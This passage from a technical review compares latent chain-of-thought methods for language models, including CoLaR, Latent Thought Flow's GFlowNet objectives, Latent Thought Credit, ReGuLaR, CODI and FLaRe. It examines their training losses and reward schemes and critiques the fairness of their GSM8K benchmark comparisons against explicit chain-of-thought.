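CoLaR, by Tan and colleagues, learns from written chains first and from rewards afterwards. Its targets are sums of the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_c$ of $c$ consecutive tokens, divided by $\sqrt c$:

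$$\bar e = \frac{1}{\sqrt c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} e_j.$$

Dividing the sum of $c$ token embeddings by $\sqrt c$, rather than by $c$ as in an ordinary average, keeps the variance about the same as that of a single embedding, because token embeddings are centred near zero and roughly uncorrelated. Averaging two of them would halve the variance. At $c=5$, averaging lowered accuracy over four arithmetic test sets by 3.4 points.

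Each training step uses a new $c$ between 1 and 5, so that users can set the amount of compression in the prompt. For the spoons problem, CoLaR produced seven latent states at $c=2$ and three at $c=5$. Tan and colleagues could read both equations, 21/7 = 3 and 5\*3 = 15, from the token embeddings closest to the seven states.

Tan and colleagues train the latent head with one of two losses. For one entry with target $e$, and leaving out constants, they are

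$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma,
\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft-MSE}} = (e-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2 - \alpha\log\sigma.
$$

The first denominator in the paper has $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$, apparently by mistake. The first loss is the negative log-likelihood, which widens the spread when the next step is uncertain. The soft-MSE loss is lowest at a spread of $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$, no matter how uncertain the next step is.

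On school arithmetic, the likelihood loss made the model too random. Average accuracy at $c=5$ was 37.6%, against 41.7% for soft-MSE. Tan and colleagues still chose the likelihood loss for the harder MATH dataset, where they expected exploration to matter more, and used the resulting model for reinforcement learning.

#### Spreading the reward over the steps

For each MATH question, CoLaR samples eight latent chains with their answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. CoLaR then averages each output's loss over its steps. In a correct output with an advantage of 1, each step has a weight of 0.2 if there are five steps and 0.1 if there are ten, so training reinforces each step more strongly in shorter correct chains.

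It also penalises the steps of short wrong chains most, which favours longer ones. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so correct and wrong outputs have the same total weight, and averaging alone doesn't guarantee shorter reasoning. During training, the chains grew from about 40 to 60 latent states while validation accuracy rose from 9% to 14%. They then shrank to about 20 while accuracy fluctuated between 14% and 16%.

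On the MATH test set, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.9% to 14.3% and cut its reasoning from 57 latent states to 10. A one-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 5.3% to 7.1%. Without the averaging, the Qwen model still reached 13.8%, but its chains grew to the 128-state limit. The Llama model's accuracy fell to zero. For the Qwen model, averaging mainly kept the chains short, and most of the accuracy gain came from the reward.

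### Rewards after variational training

In *Beyond Imitation*, Zheng and Lee (2026) argue that reinforcement learning works poorly when the latent space isn't smooth. They found that adding noise and rewards clearly improved Coconut at suitable noise levels, unlike the indirect training that Özeren and Assenmacher tried. A stronger variant of Coconut, trained to make its latent states decodable, showed no stable gain.

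The ATP-Latent system starts with variational training. A latent head samples each state, a second language model decodes the states into written steps, and a weak KL term pulls the distributions towards a standard normal. Reinforcement learning then uses questions held out from the first stage. The GRPO ratio for a latent state is the product of the density ratios of all its entries, multiplied by the probability ratio for the decision to stop or continue.

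That product is very sensitive to small changes in the means. If an update moves the mean of each of 2,048 entries by one hundredth of that entry's standard deviation, the log of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.45 across samples. About two-thirds of the samples would then have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

ATP-Latent also gives correct answers a bonus of up to 10% for coherence, which is the share of decoded equations whose result appears in another equation or in the answer. In the spoons problem, the 3 from 21/7 = 3 appears in 5\*3 = 15, and 15 is the answer, so both equations count. The reward stage raised average accuracy over four arithmetic test sets from 45.8% to 47.7%. Rewarding coherence and answer format without checking whether answers were correct still added 0.9 points.

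### Latent Thought Flow: sampling in proportion to reward

GRPO looks for chains with the highest reward. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, instead want the model to sample every chain with a probability proportional to its reward. Their system, LTF, draws latent states from normal distributions and takes its stopping probability from the language head. A chain $\tau$ can have any number of latent states $T$ from 0 to 32. Its reward is

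$$
\mathcal{R}(\tau) = \Big[\mathrm{Ver}(y,\hat y) + p(y\mid x,\tau)^{1/|y|}\Big]\, e^{-0.03\,T}.
$$

Here $\mathrm{Ver}$ is 1 if the decoded answer $\hat y$ is correct and 0 if not. The next term is the probability of the correct answer $y$, adjusted for its length $|y|$. It gives partial credit when the decoded answer is wrong. The exponential lowers the reward by about 3% for each latent state. For a correct answer with an adjusted probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.79 after two states and 1.74 after three.

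The target posterior is this reward divided by $Z$, its total over all possible chains: $p^*(\tau\mid x,y) = \mathcal{R}(\tau)/Z$. LTF trains its sampler towards this target with the method of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects step by step and learn to produce each one in proportion to its reward. Hu and colleagues used this method for written chains, and *FlowRL* (2025) does too.

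#### Balance in a two-step chain

Suppose each latent state has only two possible values, $a$ and $b$, and chains have at most two states. The rewards below add up to 2.7, which makes the target probabilities easy to compute.

| Latent chain | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer at once) | 0.1 | 4% |
| $a$ | 0.3 | 11% |
| $a, a$ | 1.8 | 67% |
| $a, b$ | 0.2 | 7% |
| $b$; $b, a$; $b, b$ | 0.1 each | 11% in total |

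Let $s_0$ be the question, $s_1$ the question followed by $a$, and $s_2$ the question followed by $a, a$. The flow $F(s)$ is the total reward of all chains that begin with $s$, so $F(s_0) = 2.7$, $F(s_1) = 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.3$ and $F(s_2) = 1.8$. To match the target, the model must stop at $s$ with a probability $\pi(s)$ equal to that state's share of the flow. The rest of the flow continues to longer chains:

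$$
F(s_t)\,\pi(s_t) = \mathcal{R}(s_t), \qquad
F(s_t)\,\big(1-\pi(s_t)\big)\, q(z_{t+1}\mid s_t) = F(s_{t+1}).
$$

In the example, the model should answer immediately with probability 0.1/2.7 = 0.037. If it continues, it should choose $a$ with probability 2.3/2.6 = 0.885. The flow into $s_1$ is then 2.7 × 0.963 × 0.885 = 2.3, as required. From $s_1$, it should stop with probability 0.3/2.3 = 0.13. If it continues, it should choose $a$ again with probability 0.9, which gives a flow of 2.3 × 0.87 × 0.9 = 1.8 into the next state.

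Nobody can add up the rewards of all chains in a real model. The equation for stopping avoids this by giving the flow as $F(s) = \mathcal{R}(s)/\pi(s)$, so LTF decodes and scores an answer after every latent state. Substituting this into the second equation and multiplying over the steps from $i$ to $j$ gives the subtrajectory balance error:

$$
\chi_{i:j} = \log \frac{\mathcal{R}(s_i)\,\prod_{t=i}^{j-1} \big(1-\pi(s_t)\big)\, q(z_{t+1}\mid s_t)\;\pi(s_j)}{\mathcal{R}(s_j)\,\pi(s_i)}.
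$$

An untrained sampler might stop with probability 1/2 at each of $s_0$ and $s_1$, always stop at $s_2$, and pick $a$ and $b$ equally often. For the chain $a, a$, both one-step errors are then $\log(1/12) \approx -2.48$, and the error over the whole chain is their sum, $\approx -4.97$. The negative errors mean the sampler gives the longer chain too little probability for its reward.

Detailed balance trains on the squares of the two one-step errors, and trajectory balance trains on the square of the whole-chain error. Subtrajectory balance uses all three squares, which gives a loss of 37. A sampler that matches the target has zero loss.

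#### Continuous latent states

LTF's latent states are continuous, so $q$ is a density and the total reward is an integral over all vectors. Zou and colleagues' equations don't guarantee that this integral is finite. Every chain has a positive reward, because the correct answer has some probability even after a bad chain. Unless the reward falls towards zero for vectors far from the origin, the integral is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist. The length penalty doesn't help, since it limits the number of vectors and not their size.

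A normal distribution also fits such a target poorly. Vectors with equal rewards should have equal densities, but a normal density is highest at its mean. With 2,048 entries, the log-density of a draw has a standard deviation of 32, whatever the mean and spread. The difference in log-reward between a good answer with a reward of 1.9 and a bad one with a reward of 0.1 is only 2.9. Unless the stopping probabilities cancel the variation in log-density, the balance loss as written can't come close to zero, so the trained sampler is at best a rough approximation of the target.

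#### Entropy weighting and the reference prior

Zou and colleagues sample 20 chains per question and give more weight to the balance errors of chains whose latent distributions have higher entropy (are more spread out). The weights affect which errors training corrects first, but not the target. Weighting raised average accuracy by 0.4 points with 5 chains per question and by 0.95 points with 20.

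The reference prior keeps early exploration near meaningful vectors. A separate branch learns to output a normal distribution that predicts embeddings of the written reasoning, and its loss also updates the shared network. The weight of this loss falls from 3 to 0.1 over 100 epochs. Without the reference prior, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 59.3%, while the chains grew from 1.9 to 2.8 latent states. The written solutions therefore mostly helped keep the reasoning short. Like ReGuLaR, LTF also uses an ordinary loss on the correct answer.

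### Matching rewards and maximising them

In the two-step example, a sampler that maximised the average reward would always choose $a, a$ and earn 1.8. A sampler that matched the target would earn 1.26 on average, because a third of its chains would have lower rewards. But if two correct chains had similar rewards, it would sample both.

Matching is itself a form of variational inference. The KL divergence from the sampler $q$ to the target is

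$$
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \mathcal{R}(\tau)] - H(q),
$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the sampler. Minimising it means raising the average log-reward and the entropy together. The last two terms, with their signs reversed, form an ELBO on $\log Z$ in which the reward takes the place of a joint probability.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking a language model for random integers from 0 to 100. Rewarding all valid numbers equally teaches the model to write valid numbers but doesn't penalize a preference for some of them. GFlowNet training brought the model's distribution close to uniform, reducing the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

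Maximising reward can also blend different solutions when the states are latent. *Latent-GRPO* (2026), whose latent states are weighted mixtures of token embeddings, describes how rewarding several correct chains can pull the first latent state to an average that leads to no correct answer. It avoids this by updating the first state from only one correct chain per question. LTF's objective favours keeping several solutions, but it samples each latent state from a normal distribution. Because that distribution has a single peak, it can't represent two separate first steps without also giving probability to the space between them.

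Zou and colleagues compared objectives on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are averages over two sets of word problems, GSM8K-Aug and ASDiv-Aug, and Date Understanding (DU), a BIG-bench set of questions about calendar dates.

| Objective | Accuracy | Latent states |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.5% | 12.3 |
| Detailed balance | 56.0% | 7.3 |
| Trajectory balance | 56.8% | 7.5 |
| LTF without entropy weighting | 58.7% | 1.9 |
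| Full LTF | 59.7% | 1.9 |

The gap between GRPO and the rest is weak evidence that matching is better than maximising. Zou and colleagues set up every baseline themselves and chose LTF's settings by a grid search on validation data. All the methods used the same reward, number of samples and maximum length, but GRPO replaced the entire loss, including the answer loss and reference prior that the two balance variants kept from LTF.

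GRPO can also do much better on latent states. Zou and colleagues' GRPO baseline reached 25.9% on GSM8K, whereas *Latent-GRPO* raised a model of the same size from 47.6% to 66.3%. The two systems differ in their latent states and initial training, and *Latent-GRPO* needed several changes because standard GRPO made training collapse. Still, its result shows that a low score for one GRPO set-up isn't enough to conclude that GRPO works poorly on latent states.

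The three balance objectives are easier to compare because only the flow loss changes. All three have the same target, so samplers that reached it would produce chains of about the same length. But the lengths include 7.5 and 1.9, so at least one sampler was far from the target. The differences in accuracy may reflect how well each loss trains the sampler.

### Separating a good latent chain from a lucky answer

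The reward for one sampled answer is a noisy measure of how good the preceding latent chain is. Suppose one chain leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and another 60%. With one answer sampled from each, the better chain scores higher only 36% of the time, and the two tie 58% of the time. With four answers from each, it scores higher 73% of the time and ties 20% of the time.

*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train latent reasoning. Its latent states are mixtures of token embeddings with random noise in the mixture weights, not draws from a normal distribution, but the credit problem is the same. For each question, the model samples $K$ latent chains and then $M$ answers from each chain. The average reward of a chain's $M$ answers determines the chain's advantage, which trains its latent steps. Each answer's advantage relative to all $KM$ answers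 trains the tokens in that answer.

An additional loss pulls the model's noise-free latent states towards the sampled chains, with more weight on chains that have a higher advantage. The main experiments use two chains with four answers each. With only two chains, normalisation gives advantages of 1 and −1 however much the average rewards differ, so rewards of 0.25 and 1 have the same effect as 0.75 and 1. The chain with the lower average reward still has 12% of the weight in the additional loss.

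On five mathematics and science tests, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.2%, compared with 69.3% for HRPO, an earlier latent method, and 68.5% for GRPO on written reasoning. With seven billion parameters, the average was 75.3%, compared with 74.1% for HRPO and 68.5% for GRPO. The lead over HRPO is small. On GSM8K, the smaller model's 1.1-point lead is about 15 of 1,319 problems.

Comparing settings of $K$ and $M$ gives more direct evidence. With eight answers in total, two chains with four answers each reached 84.5% on GSM8K, while four chains with two answers each reached 82.5%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint observed during training.

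Zhao and colleagues also measured the noise directly on 256 GSM8K questions, with four chains per question and 40 answers per chain. Before reinforcement learning, the variance in correctness between answers from the same chain was 1.5 times the variance between chains. After training, the ratio was 13, mostly because the chains for a given question had become almost equally good.

Ranking the chains is therefore harder late in training. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 0, averaging over eight answers per chain reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.26 for the initial model, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 for the trained one. Averaging gives the clearest signal early in training, when chains still differ in quality. LTF's reward reduces the same noise with a probability term that scores the correct answer directly, whichever answer the model samples.

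### Reward-defined and text-defined posteriors

LTF's posterior covers any chain of latent states after which the model answers well, whereas a text-conditioned distribution covers only the latent states that could encode a particular written step. Suppose the training solution to the spoons problem starts with 21/7. A text-based target then penalises a latent state that encodes 5/7, even though that route also leads to the correct answer, 15. An answer reward gives credit for either route and doesn't require a written solution.

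Like ReGuLaR's answer term, the reward can be high even when the answer does not depend on the latent states. The reward does not tie $z_1$ to the first reasoning segment or require as many latent states as the solution has steps. The target also shifts during training because the reward depends on the model's current answer probabilities, whereas a frozen text encoder such as FLaRe's gives a fixed target.

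LTF's posterior also differs from the Bayesian posterior of a latent-variable model, which would depend on each chain's prior probability as well. LTF's reward has no prior over the vectors, so all chains of the same length count as equally plausible before the answer is known. Hu and colleagues include the prior by using the joint probability of the question, written chain and answer as their reward. A proper prior over LTF's vectors would also make the total reward finite, which would remove the difficulty with continuous latent states.

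## Accuracy against explicit chain-of-thought on school arithmetic

A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to write equations before its answer solves 49% to 63% of the GSM8K test problems, depending on who trains it. With latent states in place of the equations, the same model solves 13% to 59%. Some of this spread reflects differences between methods, but some comes from how researchers ran the experiments, since one method, CODI, has scores of both 13% and 56%.

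In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) retrained CODI and CoLaR with the official code and compared both with an ordinary CoT model, which is a useful check on the other papers. They also introduce C-MTP, which averages the embeddings of a few consecutive tokens to form each latent state. The model samples those tokens from its language head, so it needs no latent head.

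All results below are for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Length is the average number of tokens or latent states on GSM8K, and the last four columns give accuracy in percent. For CoLaR and C-MTP, the number after the name is how many tokens each latent state stands for.

| Reported by | Method | Training data | Runs | Length | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuned CoT | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 25.6 | 49.4 | 11.9 | 59.8 | 93.2 |
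| Tan and colleagues | CoLaR-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 12.7 | 40.1 | 9.1 | 54.9 | 91.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | CODI | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 6 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | CoLaR-5 | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 5.6 | 26.6 | 6.2 | 47.1 | 87.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | ReGuLaR | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 3.7 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 50.1 | 89.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | Prompted CoT | None described | 5 | 120.4 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 27.2 | 28.3 |
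| Zou and colleagues | LTF | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 3.3 | 37.1 | 8.7 | 52.0 | 90.4 |
| Yerram and colleagues | Fine-tuned CoT | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 27.2 | 61.9 | 14.2 | 65.0 | 98.9 |
| Yerram and colleagues | CODI | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 6 | 53.0 | 12.4 | 60.3 | 99.1 |
| Yerram and colleagues | CoLaR-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 8.9 | 52.5 | 90.6 |
| Yerram and colleagues | C-MTP-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 5 | 12.1 | 53.3 | 12.6 | 62.1 | 95.3 |
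| Ouali and colleagues | Fine-tuned CoT | GSM8K-Aug | 1 | Not given | 62.5 | 14.7 | 66.5 | 97.8 |
| Ouali and colleagues | No reasoning | GSM8K-Aug, answers only | 1 | 0 | 35.0 | 7.4 | 38.1 | 67.8 |
| Ouali and colleagues | LaDiR | GSM8K-Aug and extra solutions | 1 | 3 per step | 40.6 | 8.9 | 38.6 | 81.7 |
| Ouali and colleagues | CODI | GSM8K-Aug | Taken from CODI's paper | 6 | 55.6 | 12.8 | 61.1 | 96.1 |
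| Ouali and colleagues | FLaRe | GSM8K-Aug, extra solutions and questions | 1 | 8 | 59.1 | 13.7 | 58.8 | 98.3 |

### ReGuLaR and fine-tuned chain-of-thought

In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, ReGuLaR was more accurate than CoLaR on all four test sets, averaging 45.6% against 41.7%, and used fewer latent states. When both methods used the same number of tokens per latent state, ReGuLaR was ahead at every setting they tried. It also stayed ahead when they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

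Wang and colleagues do not include explicit CoT in their comparison. Their abstract's claim that ReGuLaR surpasses CoT refers to an experiment on molecules. Tan and colleagues, whose framework Wang and colleagues used for their baselines, provide the closest figures for arithmetic. They fine-tuned the same base model on the same problems to write out its equations, and it solved 49.4% of GSM8K with 25.6 tokens and averaged 53.6% over the four sets. ReGuLaR is therefore 14.5 points behind explicit CoT on GSM8K and 8 points behind on average, with about a seventh as many reasoning steps.

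CoLaR falls between the two when it compresses less. With two tokens per state, it solves 40.1% of GSM8K and averages 48.8%, about 3 points more than ReGuLaR, but it needs 12.7 states on GSM8K instead of 3.7. Wang and colleagues' main comparison uses CoLaR's most compressed setting, so it shows that ReGuLaR is better at short lengths but not which method is more accurate when length matters less.

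### The prompted baseline in Latent Thought Flow

Zou and colleagues report 37.1% accuracy on GSM8K for LTF and 15.7% for explicit CoT. In their appendix, they write that the CoT baseline "uses chain-of-thought prompting templates" and don't mention any fine-tuning for it, though they do for iCoT, a method that gradually removes the written steps during training. The CoT baseline therefore appears to be the original Llama model with a prompt, whereas LTF was trained on GSM8K-Aug.

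The output lengths fit this reading. A model fine-tuned on GSM8K-Aug imitates its short equations, so Tan and colleagues' CoT model writes 12 tokens on SVAMP and 34 on GSM-Hard. Zou and colleagues' CoT baseline writes 120 to 122 tokens on every test set and with every base model, even though the problems differ greatly in difficulty. A limit on output length could explain this uniformity, and would also cut off many chains before they reached an answer. Zou and colleagues don't describe such a limit, so this is only a guess.

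Some of the scores are also hard to explain by reasoning ability alone. The eight-billion-parameter CoT baseline solves 89% of ASDiv-Aug but only 39% of MultiArith, where most of the fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models in the table exceed 90%. It solves 19.2% of GSM8K, whereas Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned CoT model of the same size solves 76.5%.

The CoT figure of 49.4% comes from a fine-tuned model, while the 15.7% comes from a prompted one. Tan and colleagues trained their CoT model and CoLaR on the same problems, so the difference between the two is mainly due to the form of the reasoning. The gap between LTF and the prompted model combines the effects of latent reasoning and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could account for all of it. LTF scores 12 points below the fine-tuned CoT model.

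LTF's lead over ReGuLaR rests on a fairer comparison, since both are fine-tuned latent methods. On GSM8K, Zou and colleagues measured 34.6% for ReGuLaR, close to Wang and colleagues' 34.9%, so LTF is between 2 and 3 points ahead. On SVAMP, Zou and colleagues measured 48.2% for ReGuLaR, but Wang and colleagues had reported 50.1%, which would reduce LTF's lead from 3.8 points to 1.9.

### CODI at 13% and at 56%

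CODI comes last in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with 13.3% on GSM8K. Shen and colleagues, who developed it, reported 55.6% with the same base model and training set. The low score comes from Tan and colleagues, who called the method "Distill" and said they had rebuilt it from the published description because the code and model weren't available. Wang and colleagues' figures for CODI are identical to Tan and colleagues' on all four test sets, including the confidence intervals. Zou and colleagues also give 13.3%.

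Later tests support the higher figure. Ouali and colleagues ran CODI's released weights and again got 55.6%, and Yerram and colleagues retrained the model with the official code and got 53.0%. The rebuilt version also does far worse than a model trained to answer without any reasoning, so the reproduction was probably faulty.

The set-ups differ in other ways too. Tan and colleagues stopped training after 50 epochs or 12 hours, whichever came first, and sampled answers at temperature 1, so the model often picked a token other than the most likely one. Ouali and colleagues always took the most likely token. These choices probably matter, since fine-tuned CoT also scores 13 points lower in Tan and colleagues' experiments than in Ouali and colleagues'. But CODI's two scores are 42 points apart, so the general set-up probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

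If CODI's published score replaces the reproduced one, ReGuLaR is no longer the most accurate latent method in its own comparison. CODI leads it by 21 points on GSM8K and also leads on the three transfer sets, although CODI uses six latent states and ReGuLaR uses about four or fewer. A different training recipe or less random decoding might raise ReGuLaR's score. Yerram and colleagues' rerun of CoLaR is a partial test. They used CoLaR's official scripts in the study where CODI reached 53.0%, and CoLaR scored 41.2%, close to the 40.1% that Tan and colleagues had reported. CoLaR's lower score therefore doesn't depend on who runs it, but it could still depend on the recipe in those scripts.

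### Comparison with a model that doesn't reason

Ouali and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions and answers alone. This version solves 35.0% of GSM8K, almost the same as ReGuLaR's 34.9%. Taken at face value, this would mean ReGuLaR's latent states contribute nothing on GSM8K.

The set-ups are too different to support that conclusion. Ouali and colleagues used a learning rate eight times ReGuLaR's and had the model choose the most likely token at each position, while ReGuLaR samples both its latent states and its answer. The results for iCoT suggest how much such differences can matter, because a trained iCoT model also answers without intermediate steps. It scores 36.5% in Ouali and colleagues' tests but 19.8% in Tan and colleagues' framework. If a model trained on answers alone dropped by as much, it would score about 18% there, well behind ReGuLaR.

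ReGuLaR also does better on the transfer sets. It scores 50.1% on SVAMP and 89.2% on MultiArith, compared with 38.1% and 67.8% for Ouali and colleagues' no-reasoning model. Wang and colleagues test on 600 MultiArith problems and Ouali and colleagues on 180, but this difference alone could explain the 21-point gap only if the 180 were much harder. They don't appear to be, since fine-tuned CoT scores slightly higher on them than on the 600.

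A one-billion-parameter Llama model can reach 35% on GSM8K without any reasoning steps, so ReGuLaR's similar score isn't evidence of multi-step reasoning in its latent states. LTF's 37.1% is only slightly higher.

### How close FLaRe comes to explicit chain-of-thought

FLaRe scores 59.1% on GSM8K, the highest of the latent methods in the table. This is 3.4 points below the fine-tuned CoT model, or about 45 of the 1,319 problems. KaVa, a deterministic method that refines its latent states in parallel, has the next-best score in Ouali and colleagues' full comparison, at 56.5%.

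FLaRe had more training data than the CoT model, which trained only on GSM8K-Aug. FLaRe also used alternative solutions and additional questions, and its encoder and decoder had already trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, another large collection of mathematics problems. Ouali and colleagues argue that the extra data help the language model adapt to flow matching, which its pretraining didn't cover, whereas most other methods build on its existing ability to predict one step after another. This may explain why FLaRe needs more data, but a CoT model might also improve with more questions and solutions.

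Ouali and colleagues trained the flow model without the second training stage. It solved 51.9% of GSM8K when trained on GSM8K-Aug alone and 54.0% when they added the alternative solutions. CODI solved 55.6%, so FLaRe's lead over CODI depends at least partly on the second stage, which also introduces the additional questions.

The comparison with LaDiR controls for data better. LaDiR and the first stage of FLaRe used the same problems and solutions, and FLaRe scored 55.3% after that stage, 14.7 points higher than LaDiR. However, Ouali and colleagues wrote their own version of LaDiR, which encodes equations instead of sentences. They also sampled its answers at temperature 0.7, which may have lowered its score, while FLaRe always took the most likely token.

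All of Ouali and colleagues' own results come from a single run. The choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for an accuracy near 60% on 1,319 problems. FLaRe's lead over KaVa is twice that, and a second training run could change it. On MultiArith, FLaRe's 98.3% and the CoT model's 97.8% differ by one problem out of 180.

### Different forms of written reasoning

A fine-tuned CoT model's score also depends on the text it learns to write. Yerram and colleagues trained the same Llama model on three kinds of reasoning. It solved 61.9% of GSM8K after training on bare equations, 53.7% after training on the English explanations of GSM8K-Aug-NL, and 44.0% after training on longer solutions it had written itself. However, the third training set was also smaller, because it included only problems the model had answered correctly.

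With English explanations, CODI solved 47.8% of problems, about 6 points less than explicit CoT, and still used six latent states. CoLaR-2 fell to 23.5% despite using about 36. With the longest solutions, C-MTP-2 reached 35.2% with 86 states, and CODI reached 28.4% with ten. With equations, the best latent method in these tests was Sim-CoT, which trains each latent state so that a decoder can write out a reasoning step from it. It solved 54%, 8.0 points less than explicit CoT. With the longest solutions, the gap between explicit CoT and the best latent method was 8.8 points, only slightly wider, but it grew from 13% to 20% of the CoT model's accuracy.

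Wang and colleagues also trained ReGuLaR on the English explanations, with a single latent state for the whole chain. It solved 20.2% of GSM8K, slightly more than CoLaR's 18.7% with 13 states. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of strong compression. But in Yerram and colleagues' results, CODI did much better with a short latent chain on the same kind of text, and Ouali and colleagues' model reached 35.0% without any reasoning.

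In another experiment that bears on why accuracy falls, Yerram and colleagues gave C-MTP the correct latent states for some or all of a written solution and had it generate the rest. When given the states for the whole solution, C-MTP had to generate only the answer. On English explanations, it reached 95% of the accuracy of explicit CoT under the same conditions with two tokens per state, and 88% with four. With equations, it recovered nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

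In C-MTP, averaging a few token embeddings loses little of the information needed for the answer. Most errors arise when the model has to predict the next latent state itself, and one wrong number can make every later step wrong. Wang and colleagues justify ReGuLaR's use of images on the grounds that CoLaR loses information when it adds embeddings together. Yerram and colleagues' result suggests that this loss is small at low compression, at least when the model has learned to read the averages. The result doesn't cover a state that represents a whole chain, where the loss could be much greater.

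C-MTP's results also give reason to question whether normal distributions model latent states well. C-MTP builds its states from token embeddings much as CoLaR does, but scores 12 points higher on GSM8K at two tokens per state. Yerram and colleagues attribute the gap to the training task, since predicting tokens is closer to the model's pretraining than predicting a vector's mean and spread. Unlike CoLaR, C-MTP also learns from a CoT teacher, though Yerram and colleagues report that it works well without one.

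### Models with three and eight billion parameters

Latent methods become more accurate with larger models but still trail explicit chain-of-thought. Wang and colleagues tested ReGuLaR on Llama models with up to eight billion parameters and found that it consistently outperformed CoLaR and Coconut. In Zou and colleagues' own runs on GSM8K, ReGuLaR solves 45.6% of problems with three billion parameters and 50.1% with eight billion, while LTF solves 48.3% and 53.1%. All of these models use between three and four latent states.

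At three billion parameters, Ouali and colleagues measured 72.4% for fine-tuned CoT and 39.2% for a model without reasoning. FLaRe scored 65.2%, KaVa 65.7% and CODI 59.5%. LTF is about 24 points below explicit CoT, almost the same gap as with the smaller model, although these figures come from different set-ups.

Among these papers, only Tan and colleagues report a fine-tuned CoT result at eight billion parameters, 76.5%. It comes from a separate experiment with longer written chains, of about 94 tokens. In that experiment, CoLaR-2 scored 70.8% with 47 latent states, and 71.9% with 13 after reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues report only 45.2% for CoLaR at this size, with 5.6 states. The difference in the number of latent states probably explains part of this gap, so a single score can be misleading for a method that works at several levels of compression.

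### Transfer to other arithmetic problems

GSM-Hard, one of the three transfer sets, uses very large numbers, and every method does poorly on it. Fine-tuned CoT reaches at most 14.7% with one billion parameters and 20.8% with three billion. At the smaller size, the better latent methods score between 12% and 14%, close to explicit CoT. ReGuLaR scores 8.3% and LTF 8.7%, while the no-reasoning model scores 7.4%.

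SVAMP is harder for FLaRe, which scores 66.2% with three billion parameters, well below CODI's 71.2% and explicit CoT's 73.4%. Ouali and colleagues suggest that irrelevant numbers are the reason, since they appear in nearly half of the SVAMP problems but rarely in GSM8K-Aug. In Zou and colleagues' tests at this size, ReGuLaR scores 62.3% and LTF 65.5%, ahead of the no-reasoning model's 56.7%.

MultiArith stops being informative as models grow. In Ouali and colleagues' tests, the three-billion-parameter model already solves 96.7% of it without reasoning. ReGuLaR and LTF score lower in Zou and colleagues' tests, at 91.3% and 92.9%. An average that includes MultiArith can hide differences in multi-step reasoning.

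None of these sets directly tests whether a model can handle a new combination of steps. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the problems in GSM8K-Aug use one of 100 structures, where problems with the same structure have the same operations in the same arrangement. They held out some structures during training and tested the models on them. CODI solved 27.1% of the held-out problems with three steps and 13.8% of those with four, while C-MTP solved 42.9% and 24.0%. CODI's high GSM8K score therefore seems to depend partly on familiar structures. Yerram and colleagues didn't include ReGuLaR, LTF or FLaRe in this test.

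### MarCos without pretraining

Liu and colleagues report that MarCos solved 18.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 13.3% for explicit CoT. They trained both models from scratch on GSM8K-Aug problems with English solutions so that any advantage would come from the architecture and not from earlier training.

The CoT model has about 500 million parameters, while MarCos consists of several networks of about that size. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because a CoT model with three billion parameters did no better, at 12.7%. But the gain depends on the training text and test set. On MultiArith, the smaller CoT model was 1.5 points ahead of MarCos. When the models were trained on equations, MarCos's lead on GSM8K fell to 3.8 points over the smaller CoT model and 1.4 over the larger one.

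These scores are much lower than those of pretrained models, so they are weak evidence of whether MarCos could replace written reasoning in practice. When Liu and colleagues started from a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model, MarCos scored 56.5% on GSM8K, compared with 61.6% for explicit CoT. On SVAMP, MarCos was ahead by 1.8 points. The pretrained versions of MarCos are deterministic, so even their successes aren't evidence for variational latent reasoning.

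With a pretrained Qwen model of 500 million parameters, MarCos beat explicit CoT on GSM8K, 43.8% to 41.6%. For the instruction-tuned version of that model, Ouali and colleagues got 59.7% with fine-tuned CoT and cite another group's result of 50.6%. MarCos's lead of 2.2 points is small, since CoT baselines for the same model can differ by nine points.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The CoT model and the latent model need to start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same problems and written solutions. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may come from fine-tuning, as in Zou and colleagues' comparison with a prompted model, or from additional data, as may be the case with FLaRe. If a latent method needs extra questions, the CoT model should train on them too.

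Researchers should put the same effort into tuning each method, because identical training settings may include a learning rate that suits one method but not another. They should also check their version of a baseline against its published score, which would have flagged the 13.3% result for CODI.

The test procedure has to match too, including the problems, the randomness of decoding and the number of attempts. LTF's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 37.1% with one latent chain to 38.7% with ten, so a method that draws several chains should be compared with a CoT model that can also draw several. A method that aims to shorten reasoning can't match CoT's reasoning length, but researchers can measure accuracy at several lengths. The same experiment should include a model trained on answers alone, to show how accurate the base model can be without reasoning steps.

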